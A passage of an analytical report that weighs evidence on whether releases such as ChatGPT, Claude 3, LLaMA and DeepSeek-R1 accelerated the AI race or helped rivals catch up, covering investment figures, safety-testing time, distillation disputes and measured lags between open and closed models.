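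| Damage to other services, such as forums | Difference-in-differences or synthetic control | Comparison groups soon feel the effect too |
| Catastrophic misuse | Process tracing of attempts and near misses | Too few events to estimate a rate |

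## Did past releases speed up the race between developers?

ChatGPT sped up at least one rival, Google, which reorganised teams and hurried out products. Newspapers reported these decisions within weeks. It is much less clear how much sooner advanced AI will arrive as a result. Estimates run from one week to about four months, and all of them are informed guesses. For later releases, such as Claude 3, even the effect on rivals' launch dates is a matter of opinion.

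### How a release can speed up a race

People often say that a release is "bad for race dynamics". The phrase covers at least five mechanisms, which leave different evidence:

- **More investment.** A successful product draws money into AI. The evidence would be spending above what companies had forecast before the release, especially on AI chips.
- **Earlier rival launches.** A rival ships sooner than it had planned. Its internal schedules from before and after the release would show this.
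- **Less testing.** A rival cuts safety tests to save time. Test schedules, testers' accounts and overruled objections would show this.
- **Staff moved from safety to capabilities.** Reassignment orders would show it, as would changes in how a company divides staff and computing power between the two.
- **Proof that something is possible.** A rival learns that an approach works and stops spending time on others. Its research plans would change soon after the release.

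Knowing that a feature exists can be enough to suggest how to build it. Language models normally write from left to right, so it was not obvious how OpenAI had built one that could fill a gap in the middle of a document. An outside observer guessed, just from knowing that the feature existed, that OpenAI had rearranged its training documents by moving a passage from the middle to the end.

Extra money and research staff can make more capable models arrive sooner. Rushing out a finished model makes that model available sooner, but may do little to speed up later ones.

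### The launch of ChatGPT

Fear of rivals was part of the reason ChatGPT came out when it did. The New York Times reported in February 2023 that OpenAI had been preparing its next model, GPT-4, when executives told staff in mid-November 2022 to release a chatbot built on an older one. Some executives worried that other companies would upstage OpenAI with their own chatbots before GPT-4 was ready, and they also wanted feedback from users. ChatGPT appeared about two weeks later, on 30 November. Competitive pressure therefore existed before the release as well as after it, and it did not require a rival product on the market. Anthropic, for example, had a chatbot it had not released.

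Google had announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but had not turned it into a widely available chatbot. In December 2022 The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. Google reassigned staff, including people from its research and trust-and-safety departments, to build and release AI products. In January 2023 the newspaper reported that Google planned more than 20 new products and a fast track through internal reviews. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February and opened it to the public on 21 March. Bloomberg later reported that Google had overruled members of its safety team who thought Bard was not ready for general use.

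This is good evidence for three of the mechanisms: an earlier launch, less caution before it and staff moved away from safety work. The orders came within weeks of the release, and the people who described them said ChatGPT was the reason. It remains uncertain how long Google would otherwise have waited. The evidence that ChatGPT showed such a model was possible is weaker, because Google already knew how to build one and the release mainly showed that the public wanted it.

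Microsoft's investment in OpenAI is harder to attribute to ChatGPT's release. The company announced a multibillion-dollar investment on 23 January 2023, which the press put at $10 billion. But The Wall Street Journal had reported in October 2022, more than a month before ChatGPT came out, that the two companies were in advanced talks about more funding. ChatGPT therefore did not start the deal, though it may have raised the sum or hastened the signing. Microsoft did welcome the contest with Google. When it added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", referring to Google.

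### The argument over $10 billion

The most detailed attempt to quantify ChatGPT's effect appeared in early 2023, in comments on a post by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI. Christiano had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. In the post, he assessed whether that research had done more good than harm.

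A critic replied that ChatGPT alone should count as roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. The critic attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF, arguing that it was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and earlier models.

Christiano disagreed with both steps. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mostly because OpenAI had trained it to converse and made it easy for anyone to use, and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought training on examples of good conversations would have had nearly the same effect, and that the public would have noticed eventually, probably when GPT-4 came out. He considered it reasonable to call the release a destructive decision, but not to count all the investment as additional. He preferred to ask how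 much investment the release had brought forward, and by how long.

GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, about fifteen weeks after ChatGPT. If Christiano was right about the timing, not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed the excitement by about that long. Developers who received $10 billion fifteen weeks early would have the extra money only for those fifteen weeks.

Christiano also objected that if people credited every important event with an effect this large, the effects would add up to far more than the total investment to be explained. The critic replied that total investment in AI in 2023 might be $200–500 billion, counting spending inside companies such as Google and Microsoft. It might vary by about 50 percent from year to year, and about half of that variation might depend on which products succeeded. On those estimates, the success of products would account for $50–125 billion, and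 $10 billion would be 8–20 percent of that.

Christiano then accepted that $10 billion was plausible, as a 2–5 percent rise in a very broadly defined total. He also corrected his own objection. The variances of independent causes add up, and each variance is the square of that cause's typical effect. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

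The two still disagreed about how much sooner the ChatGPT release would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Christiano guessed that a 2–5 percent rise in total investment would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the rise lasted only a year. Overall, he guessed that forgoing the release would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. The critic guessed 8–16 weeks, partly because the extra money would go more directly into AGI research than most AI investment does, and suggested multiplying its effect by three to five to account for this. The critic also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race drastically, and expected the initial investment to attract more.

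Another commenter doubted the total. If four large companies each spent $50 billion, and each researcher cost $900,000 a year including equipment, each company would need about 55,000 people working on AI, out of a workforce of 100,000–200,000. The commenter thought the major companies were more likely to spend about $50 billion combined. Changing one assumption at a time and scaling Christiano's figures in proportion shows how much each assumption matters.

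| Assumption about the $10 billion | AGI arrives earlier by |
|---|---|
| A lasting rise of 2–5 percent (Christiano) | 1–2 weeks |
| The same rise for one year only (Christiano) | Less than 1 week |
| A lasting rise, with the money 3–5 times as relevant to AGI | 3–10 weeks |
| A lasting rise of 20 percent, from a total of $50 billion | 8–10 weeks |

Most of the gap therefore comes from disagreement over how much of what people call AI investment contributes to AGI. The multiplier and the smaller total both adjust for this, so using both would make the same adjustment twice. If the total already excludes ordinary AI applications, the new money should not get extra weight for going elsewhere. The other large assumption is how long the extra investment lasts. Neither side had data on that, and no one had data on how many weeks a given rise in investment brings AGI forward.

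### From earlier products to earlier AGI

Later in 2023, another commenter made a broader claim in a reply to Holden Karnofsky, a grantmaker who writes about AI risk and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. The commenter guessed that Anthropic's existence had shortened the time to AGI by three to five months. The commenter argued that without Anthropic, OpenAI would have had no serious competitor and would probably have released both ChatGPT and GPT-4 later, and that each new feature from one company then forced the other to find something more impressive.

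This claim is about the effect of Anthropic's existence, and most of it does not depend on anything Anthropic had released. OpenAI launched ChatGPT before Anthropic had a public product, so if Anthropic hastened that launch, it did so because OpenAI feared what Anthropic and others might release.

Karnofsky replied that it is a big leap to assume that a product appearing some months early makes AGI appear the same number of months early. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, it and its rivals would have continued their research. The leading companies already had enough money to work at close to full speed until GPT-4, which would have been just as impressive. But policymakers would have started paying attention later, so the early release gave regulators a head start.

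The commenter countered that the speed-up could be more than the number of months the product came early, because earlier investment brings in talent and chips sooner, and better AI then helps to build the next AI. Karnofsky did not see why it would be. He thought something was almost bound to bring in that money and talent before AGI, so starting three months early should speed up AGI's arrival by at most about three months.

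This rests on two simple models of investment. In one, money and talent arrive a fixed time after excitement begins, so a release fifteen weeks early brings them fifteen weeks sooner. In the other, investors respond to how capable the best models are, so the launch date of a chatbot built on an older model hardly matters. Karnofsky guessed that the truth was somewhere in between.

His distinction also helps to compare the earlier estimates. If a similar burst of excitement would have come fifteen weeks later without ChatGPT's release, Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks implies that 7–27 percent of that head start carried through to AGI, and the critic's estimate of 8–16 weeks implies 53–107 percent. The top of the critic's range exceeds the head start itself, so it requires either compounding of the kind Karnofsky doubted or a longer wait before the public noticed.

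Karnofsky had been more worried about acceleration in mid-2022, but he thought that once ChatGPT was out, another competitor would add much less to it. If he was right, the same kind of release can do serious harm early in a race but little harm later, and an evaluator should not apply an estimate for ChatGPT to the models that followed.

### Spending, release intervals and testing time

Company accounts allow a partial check of the investment claims, and they show that total capital spending did not jump in 2023. Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $31.5 billion in 2022 and $32.3 billion in 2023. In October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, Meta forecast spending $34–39 billion in 2023, but it spent about $28 billion.

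Sales of AI chips, however, rose sharply in 2023. Nvidia's data-centre business, which sells most of the chips used to train large models, took in between $3.6 billion and $3.8 billion in each of the four quarters to January 2023. It took in $10.3 billion in the quarter to July 2023 and $14.5 billion in the next. Cloud companies apparently moved money from things such as offices and ordinary servers to AI chips, and new buyers joined them. An evaluator who looked only at total spending would have missed most of the change. Total spending rose later, with Alphabet's reaching $52.5 billion in 2024.

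Nvidia's sales jumped soon after ChatGPT's release, but GPT-4 also came out in those months, and Nvidia had a new generation of chips to sell. The figures show that investment in AI accelerated sharply in 2023, but there are still only guesses about how much of it would have come later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT.

Intervals between releases are a poor measure of whether the race sped up. OpenAI took about 33 months to go from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about 29 months to go from GPT-4 to GPT-5, so by this measure it hardly accelerated. But it released several other important models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, including GPT-4o and its first reasoning models. Developers decide what to call a new generation, and they can release the same progress in a few large steps or many small ones.

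Testing time shrank at OpenAI. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers had six months with GPT-4, while some testers of a new model had less than a week. People familiar with the process blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the work more efficient, so the shorter period may not have reduced scrutiny proportionately. Staff told The Washington Post in 2024 that the company had squeezed safety tests for GPT-4o into a single week to meet its launch date. OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference, so the pressure may have come as much from the conference as from any model already on sale.

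### Claude 3

Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, about a year after GPT-4. It matched or beat the best models then available on many tests, which surprised people who thought Anthropic was avoiding advancing the frontier. One defence of the release went through the possible harms one by one and concluded that it probably did no net harm.

According to the defence, if Claude 3 led OpenAI to ship its next model three months early, OpenAI could save the time by cutting safety tests or product development. It could hardly cut training, because it needed a model better than Claude 3. Few people expected the next model to be catastrophic, so the main danger of cutting its tests was the precedent for later, more dangerous models. A badly tested model might even embarrass OpenAI into testing the following one properly, as the first Bing chatbot had embarrassed Microsoft with its erratic and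 hostile replies.

OpenAI might also have moved resources from safety to capabilities. The author thought existing safety researchers would be hard to move to capabilities work and that outsiders would have heard about such a move, but accepted that future hires and computing power could still go to capabilities. Claude 3 was only slightly ahead of GPT-4, which limited the pressure on OpenAI. OpenAI would have been more likely to change its plans if Claude 3 had been as good as the model OpenAI expected to release ten months later.

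The author weighed these costs against Anthropic's influence on other companies' safety policies. Anthropic had published a policy that tied precautions to a model's dangerous abilities, and OpenAI later published one of its own. The author acknowledged that the idea came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, so OpenAI might have adopted it anyway.

The defence also covered what rivals could learn from Claude 3 itself. Google had already published results for its Gemini Ultra model, so rivals could learn something new only from advances specific to Claude 3. The author doubted that OpenAI was unaware of any such advances, and estimated that the release would, at worst, shorten the time to AGI by three months. Like the other figures, this estimate was a judgement without supporting data, and only people inside OpenAI could have checked it.

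Later events give limited support to each side. OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, so Claude 3 did not provoke a quick launch of the next generation. But in May 2024 OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, set up to work on controlling AI much more capable than people, after both of the team's leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had taken a back seat to products. Fortune then reported that the team had never received the 20 percent of computing power that OpenAI had promised it. Outsiders learned of the problem, as the defence predicted, but only after OpenAI had turned down the team's requests for months. Some of those refusals came before Claude 3, so the model cannot have caused them all.

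### Anthropic's "race to the top"

By 2026 other developers were often trying to catch up with Anthropic, and the argument had moved from one release to the company's whole strategy. Zarkesh (2026), who joined Anthropic in October 2024 and led an internal research infrastructure team, wrote in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* that he had left partly because he was no longer confident that the company's existence made the world better off.

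In Zarkesh's account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on capabilities at all, then decided to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and finally came to see pushing towards recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) as desirable. He believes it sped up the race by advancing the frontier, by helping Chinese developers who trained their models on Claude's outputs, and by putting pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement. He thinks Anthropic's hostility towards competitors and China did even more damage, by making cooperation harder. In his view the two problems are connected, because a company that justifies its speed by distrusting its rivals has a reason to keep distrusting them.

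He also credits Anthropic for its safety research, its work on regulation, and several costly recent decisions, including delaying its next large training run and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work. Critics of releases usually fear the opposite shift, from safety work to capabilities.

Zarkesh saw Anthropic's reasoning from inside the company, so his account of how its strategy changed is credible. His claim about OpenAI and Google is harder to assess. He has spoken to many people at other companies since leaving, but he does not identify a decision that OpenAI or Google made because of a particular Anthropic model. His informed testimony is about Anthropic as a whole, so it does not show the effect of any one release.

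Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had defended the strategy a month earlier. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI had listed actions by Anthropic that seemed to contradict its calls for caution. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), these included making deals for $500 billion of computing power, spending heavily on accelerating AI research internally, and ending its commitment to slow down alone if it could not show its models were safe.

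Amodei replied that Anthropic pursues a "race to the top", in which it builds AI responsibly and succeeds commercially to show competitors that they can do the same, which raises standards across the industry. He argued that this works far better when the company is at the frontier. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he listed nine decisions that had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer, including support for California's AI safety law SB 53 and a four-month delay in making its Mythos-class models generally available. He called the computing deals and similar items ordinary business, and conceded that Anthropic could have handled some of Calvin's other examples better.

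The nine decisions are evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue for safety, but not yet that competitors followed. To show a race to the top, an evaluator would need to find safety measures that rivals would not have adopted without Anthropic. Even CA23 (2026), a severe critic, accepts in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

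Amodei and Zarkesh both assume that rivals respond to what Anthropic does, though Amodei emphasises their response to its safety measures and Zarkesh their response to its capabilities. Anyone who believes that rivals copy Anthropic's precautions, but would develop AI just as fast if Anthropic didn't exist, has to explain why its capabilities don't affect them too. One possible explanation is Karnofsky's point that the leading companies were already going about as fast as they could. That is more plausible for the few months before GPT-4 than over several years, when companies can raise money, build data centres and change what they research.

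### The estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled

In November 2026 METR published an outside estimate of Anthropic's pace of AI development, after its researchers had spent about eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported for the Associated Press that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. On benchmarks, it appeared to have made as much progress in the past year as in the two years from October 2023.

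According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how researchers analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include models from other developers. Most of the tasks have answers that a computer can grade, so progress on messier work may have been slower. METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80 percent of it.

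This is the best measurement in the dispute, but it compares Anthropic only with its own past. It does not estimate how fast OpenAI or Google would have moved without Anthropic, so it does not measure whether the race sped up. Nor does it show an effect of releases, since a company can use its own models to speed up research without selling them. Releases may still have contributed indirectly by earning money for staff and computing power.

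METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and described the aim as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes that rivals could move faster if they knew more about how Anthropic works. The redactions also make the estimate harder for outsiders to check, so measuring acceleration in public can conflict with trying not to cause more of it.

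### Would rivals continue regardless?

How much a release accelerates the race depends on what rivals would do without it. People also disagree about this question when they debate whether a developer should stop on its own. The essayist Scott Alexander objects to what he calls SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes him defining it as the position that safety-minded companies must stop whether or not they expect the race to continue without them, and that their employees should quit.

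Alexander prefers a global pause but doubts it will happen. If it doesn't, he wants the companies that take the danger most seriously to lead, which they can't do if they stop. Mowshowitz disagrees with most of the essay but calls this its strongest point. Mowshowitz thinks advancing capabilities uses up time the world needs, and that employees who quit and raise the alarm make a pause more likely.

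Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that Alexander has picked a weak version of the proposal. In Irving's version, a leading company stops capabilities research, defines the pause on its own terms and invites others to join. Its capabilities staff move to safety and product work instead of losing their jobs. If the pause does not lead others to pause, the company resumes training, so the plan does not require assuming beforehand whether rivals will stop.

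Suppose a company with a three-month lead pauses for one month. There is a 20 percent chance that its rivals join, and then everyone pauses for a year. Otherwise the company resumes after the month. The expected delay to the frontier from a joint pause is 2.4 months, and the company can expect to lose 0.8 months of its lead. If the chance of rivals joining is only 2 percent, the expected delay falls to about a week, and the expected loss rises to almost a full month. Alexander's pessimism about rivals would then be a good reason not to try. The size of the lead also matters. CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead when it comes to rely on one, and a one-month pause would use that up.

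Irving concedes that a conditional promise is hard to carry out, because the company must later judge from ambiguous evidence whether rivals have responded, and companies seldom act on such evidence. A rival might announce a pause and continue in secret, or slow down for reasons of its own.

Alexander has since stressed that he does not oppose bargaining. In a reply quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), he ranks a mutual pause that includes governments first and a pause among the most safety-minded companies second. The remaining disagreement is over what a company should do before any such agreement exists. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin objects that rivals can reason the same way. If each side is sure that it is the responsible one, each has grounds to speed up, and the belief that others will race regardless becomes partly self-fulfilling.

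There is now some early evidence of how rivals respond to restraint. Amodei publicly called for a slower pace in September 2026, and Anthropic has since taken some steps on its own, including the delayed training run. OpenAI then published figures on how well its models predict text, a closely guarded measure of progress in training. Zarkesh regards this as a real act of good faith, because OpenAI had no assurance that competitors would do the same, but he notes that OpenAI may expect to benefit commercially from a limit based on that measure. Publishing the figures does not itself slow development, so a stronger test would be whether OpenAI or Google postpones a training run of its own while Anthropic's is on hold.

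## How far did releases help others catch up?

By most measures, open-weight models match the general abilities of the best closed models three to eight months after the closed models appear. Earlier releases helped them catch up, but nobody has measured how much. This makes it harder to judge any single release. If a release helped rivals catch up, the date they did so does not show how long the world would have waited for similar abilities without it.

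### How abilities spread between developers

Other developers can learn from a model's weights, its outputs, its published methods, its behaviour or the people who built it. Some of these channels depend on release much more than others.

An open-weight release gives others the whole model, so they don't have to pay for the original training. Otherwise, they can get the weights only through a leak or theft.

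Distillation works on closed models too. A developer sends questions to a stronger "teacher" model and trains a weaker "student" model on the answers, so paid access to the teacher is enough. DeepSeek tested distillation using its own R1 as the teacher and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models as students. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that R1 solved 79.8 percent of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. A student with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6 percent, and one with 1.5 billion solved 28.9 percent. When DeepSeek instead trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by trial and error, much as it had trained R1, the model solved only 47 percent.

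Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, lets a developer approach a frontier model's broad abilities with several times less computing power. About 4 billion tokens (word fragments) are enough to distil R1, and the Chinese developer MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But distilled models often do better on benchmarks than in general use, and a developer still needs to do its own trial-and-error training to build a strong reasoning model. Outsiders also cannot distil a model that its developer never lets them use.

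Methods can spread without a release. DeepMind presented the results of AlphaFold 2, its protein-structure model, in late 2020 but did not publish the code until the following July. Within seven months of the presentation, a small academic team came close to reproducing the model from limited public information. Rivals can also infer a method from a product. OpenAI hid the full reasoning of o1, its first reasoning model, and published little about its training, yet several developers had their own reasoning models within months. Using o1 let them study its strengths, but they could have learned that the approach worked from OpenAI's announced results alone.

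Researchers can join a rival whether or not the model they worked on is released. Both researchers and methods move in both directions between small and large developers, so Epoch AI doubts that either kind of movement helps small developers much more than large ones. Even a developer that understood a new method immediately might need three months to train a model with it.

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. Epoch AI thinks distillation narrows a gap of that size several-fold but doesn't close it. If so, distillation helps small developers more than anything except published weights, and a frontier developer can prevent it by keeping its model in-house.

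### Measured catch-up times

Evaluators usually take an open-weight model's score and look up when a closed model first reached it. Epoch AI does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. *Open-weight models* lists Epoch AI's earlier results. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of the index for cyber abilities. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days that open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its own hacking tests.

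The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) borrows a method from school examinations. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) treats each model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question, and assumes that

probability that model i solves task j = σ(θ(i) − δ(j))

where θ(i) is the model's ability, δ(j) is the task's difficulty, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, and rescales them so that 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds on any task. Where DeepSeek's model would succeed half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 93 percent of the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) uses a similar method.

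| Evaluator and date | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | About 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, general ability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, ECI | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and US models, general ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and US models, cyber | About 4 months |
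| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed models, cyber | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo and closed models | 177 days |

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models, open and closed together, have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

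The choice of tests explains much of the spread. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about two months behind the frontier. CAISI found a gap of eight months, using a list of tests that it fixed in advance and that included some unpublished ones. *How far behind are open models* puts the gap at 4–6 months on public benchmarks and 8–10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model for public tests, and the questions can leak into training data.

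The gap also varies by subject. In July 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published 35 benchmark results for its Kimi K3 model, which beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of them, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of software exploit in 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so in about 20.

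All these lags measure how long open-weight models took to reach a level that closed models had already passed. AISI warns that its figure does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jumps in cyber ability of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* argues that the gap widens and narrows in cycles, as a leading developer finds a new approach and the others then work out what it did. An average lag is therefore a poor guide to the lag after any particular release.

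### Why the observed lag is not the replacement lag

The replacement lag is the time a rival would have taken to match a model if it had not been released. If developer B matched developer A's model in five months by training on its outputs, but would otherwise have needed twelve, the observed lag is five months and the replacement lag is twelve.

The two figures differ by the time the release saved B. The computing power saved gives a rough estimate of that time. If distillation cuts the computing power B needs to a third, and B's effective computing power (counting better methods as well as more chips) grows tenfold a year, the release saves B log 3 / log 10 of a year, or nearly six months. Both inputs are assumptions, but they show that the help could easily be as large as the observed lag.

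The observed lag can also overstate the wait for a replacement, because a replacement can come from any developer and most of the figures above follow only open-weight or Chinese ones. If another closed developer, working independently, was two months behind A, customers would have waited only two months for equivalent abilities, however long B took. B could also have distilled that developer's model instead of A's. In that case, A's release helped B only by letting it start distilling two months sooner.

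### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Meta reported that the 13-billion-parameter model beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 on most benchmarks. Meta offered the weights for non-commercial use to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Meta asked sites to remove copies, but the files kept circulating.

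Developers built on LLaMA within days. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, software that ran the model on an ordinary laptop. Three days later researchers at Stanford University released Alpaca, which they had made for less than $600 by training the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. Vicuna, released at the end of March, was a version of LLaMA trained on about 70,000 conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT. Its developers reported that it reached 90 percent of ChatGPT's quality, as judged by GPT-4.

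Both projects combined downloaded weights with distillation, which looked like a very cheap way to catch up. In May a Google researcher argued in a leaked memo that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over open models. But researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found the same month that models trained this way mostly copied ChatGPT's style and closed little of the gap in factual accuracy.

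The leak probably mattered less than the research release. Alpaca and Vicuna came from academics, who were already eligible for access under Meta's original terms, so something like them would probably have appeared without the leak. The leak did let hobbyists and companies run and modify the models without Meta's approval, although the licence still barred commercial use.

They might not have waited long for a similar model without the leak. On 5 May MosaicML released MPT-7B, which it said matched the smallest LLaMA and which businesses could use freely. Meta released Llama 2 for most commercial uses on 18 July. The leak therefore gave the public a model of this kind about two months early, or four and a half if only Meta's own next release counts. MosaicML trained MPT-7B on a trillion tokens, the same number Meta used for the smallest LLaMA, and may have needed longer than it did without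 Meta's paper as a guide. The paper would have been public without the leak, so two months is a reasonable estimate of the leak's effect, but it may be too short for the effect of Meta's decision to publish and share LLaMA at all.

LLaMA's design also spread further than its weights. DeepSeek's first general language model, released in late 2023, largely followed it.

### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, about four months after OpenAI's preview of o1. The licence for its weights let anyone use, sell and distil the model. An accompanying paper described how DeepSeek had taught R1 to reason, mainly by rewarding it for correct answers to problems that a computer could check. DeepSeek also released six smaller models distilled from R1. R1 showed its full reasoning, which made it more useful than o1 for training other models.

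Baidu, which had defended closed models, published the weights of its ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek as a reason. The researcher Nathan Lambert observed that some Chinese companies began building foundation models only after DeepSeek's success, and that many needed just six months to come close to the best open models (quoted in Willison, 2025). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, reports that DeepSeek's products helped drive a rapid rise in the worldwide use of Chinese models (NIST). This is some of the best evidence that a release helped others catch up, though Alibaba had already published an open-weight reasoning model, QwQ, in November 2024. Without R1, others could have learned from that line of models instead, probably a few months later.

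Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent on 27 January, a week after R1's release, and the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value. DeepSeek's app had by then reached the top of Apple's download chart, and investors apparently sold because they thought developers would now need fewer chips. But developers did not cut back, and in April Meta raised its forecast of capital spending for 2025 from $60–65 billion to $64–72 billion. The fall in Nvidia's shares therefore shows that R1 surprised investors, but not that it slowed spending on AI.

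OpenAI's response to R1 is harder to interpret. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the competition invigorating and promised to bring some releases forward. OpenAI launched the reasoning model o3-mini on 31 January, but R1 cannot explain that date, because Altman had said on 17 January, before R1 came out, that o3-mini would ship in about two weeks. R1 is a better explanation for changes in OpenAI's openness. When asked in January about publishing weights, Altman said the company had been on the wrong side of history. OpenAI began to show users more of its models' reasoning in February, and in August it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

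### The dispute over distillation

Within days of R1's release, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek's researchers later wrote in *Nature* that they had not done so deliberately, but that the web pages in their training data contained many answers from OpenAI's models.

In September 2026 the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a much broader accusation. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from American models, using resellers called "transfer stations" to get around regional bans and sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies conclude that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy. They also state that Moonshot trained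 Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

The advisory is weakest on R1. It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, the model on which R1 was built. At least eight of them came out after R1, and one, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not come out until late September 2025. DeepSeek could have used these later models for later versions of its own, but not for the R1 that alarmed investors.

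China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in the state-run *Global Times*.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (AsiaOne, 2026) and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. In one early case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model. An earlier Reuters review, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne,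 2026), found distillation in military research as well.

The documents show that distillation is common, but Reuters' sources disagreed about how much it has helped Chinese developers catch up. A US official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

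The agencies infer distillation's importance largely from its scale, which is a poor guide. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the 100 billion tokens that MiniMax may have taken from Claude would be under 1 percent of a total that size. Yet 4 billion tokens of good examples can transfer much of R1's reasoning. A better test would be to train the same model with and without the American outputs and compare the results, but only the accused companies could do this at full scale.

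The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is comparatively weak at hacking. That would make sense if the safeguards on American models stop outsiders from collecting their best answers about hacking. But Moonshot may simply have spent less effort on cyber training.

If the US official is right, American developers' releases have shortened the observed lag considerably, and the replacement lag is much longer than the three to eight months measured. If the other two are right, Chinese developers would have caught up nearly as fast without those releases, and any one American release made less difference.

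### Assessing a release that nobody can reverse

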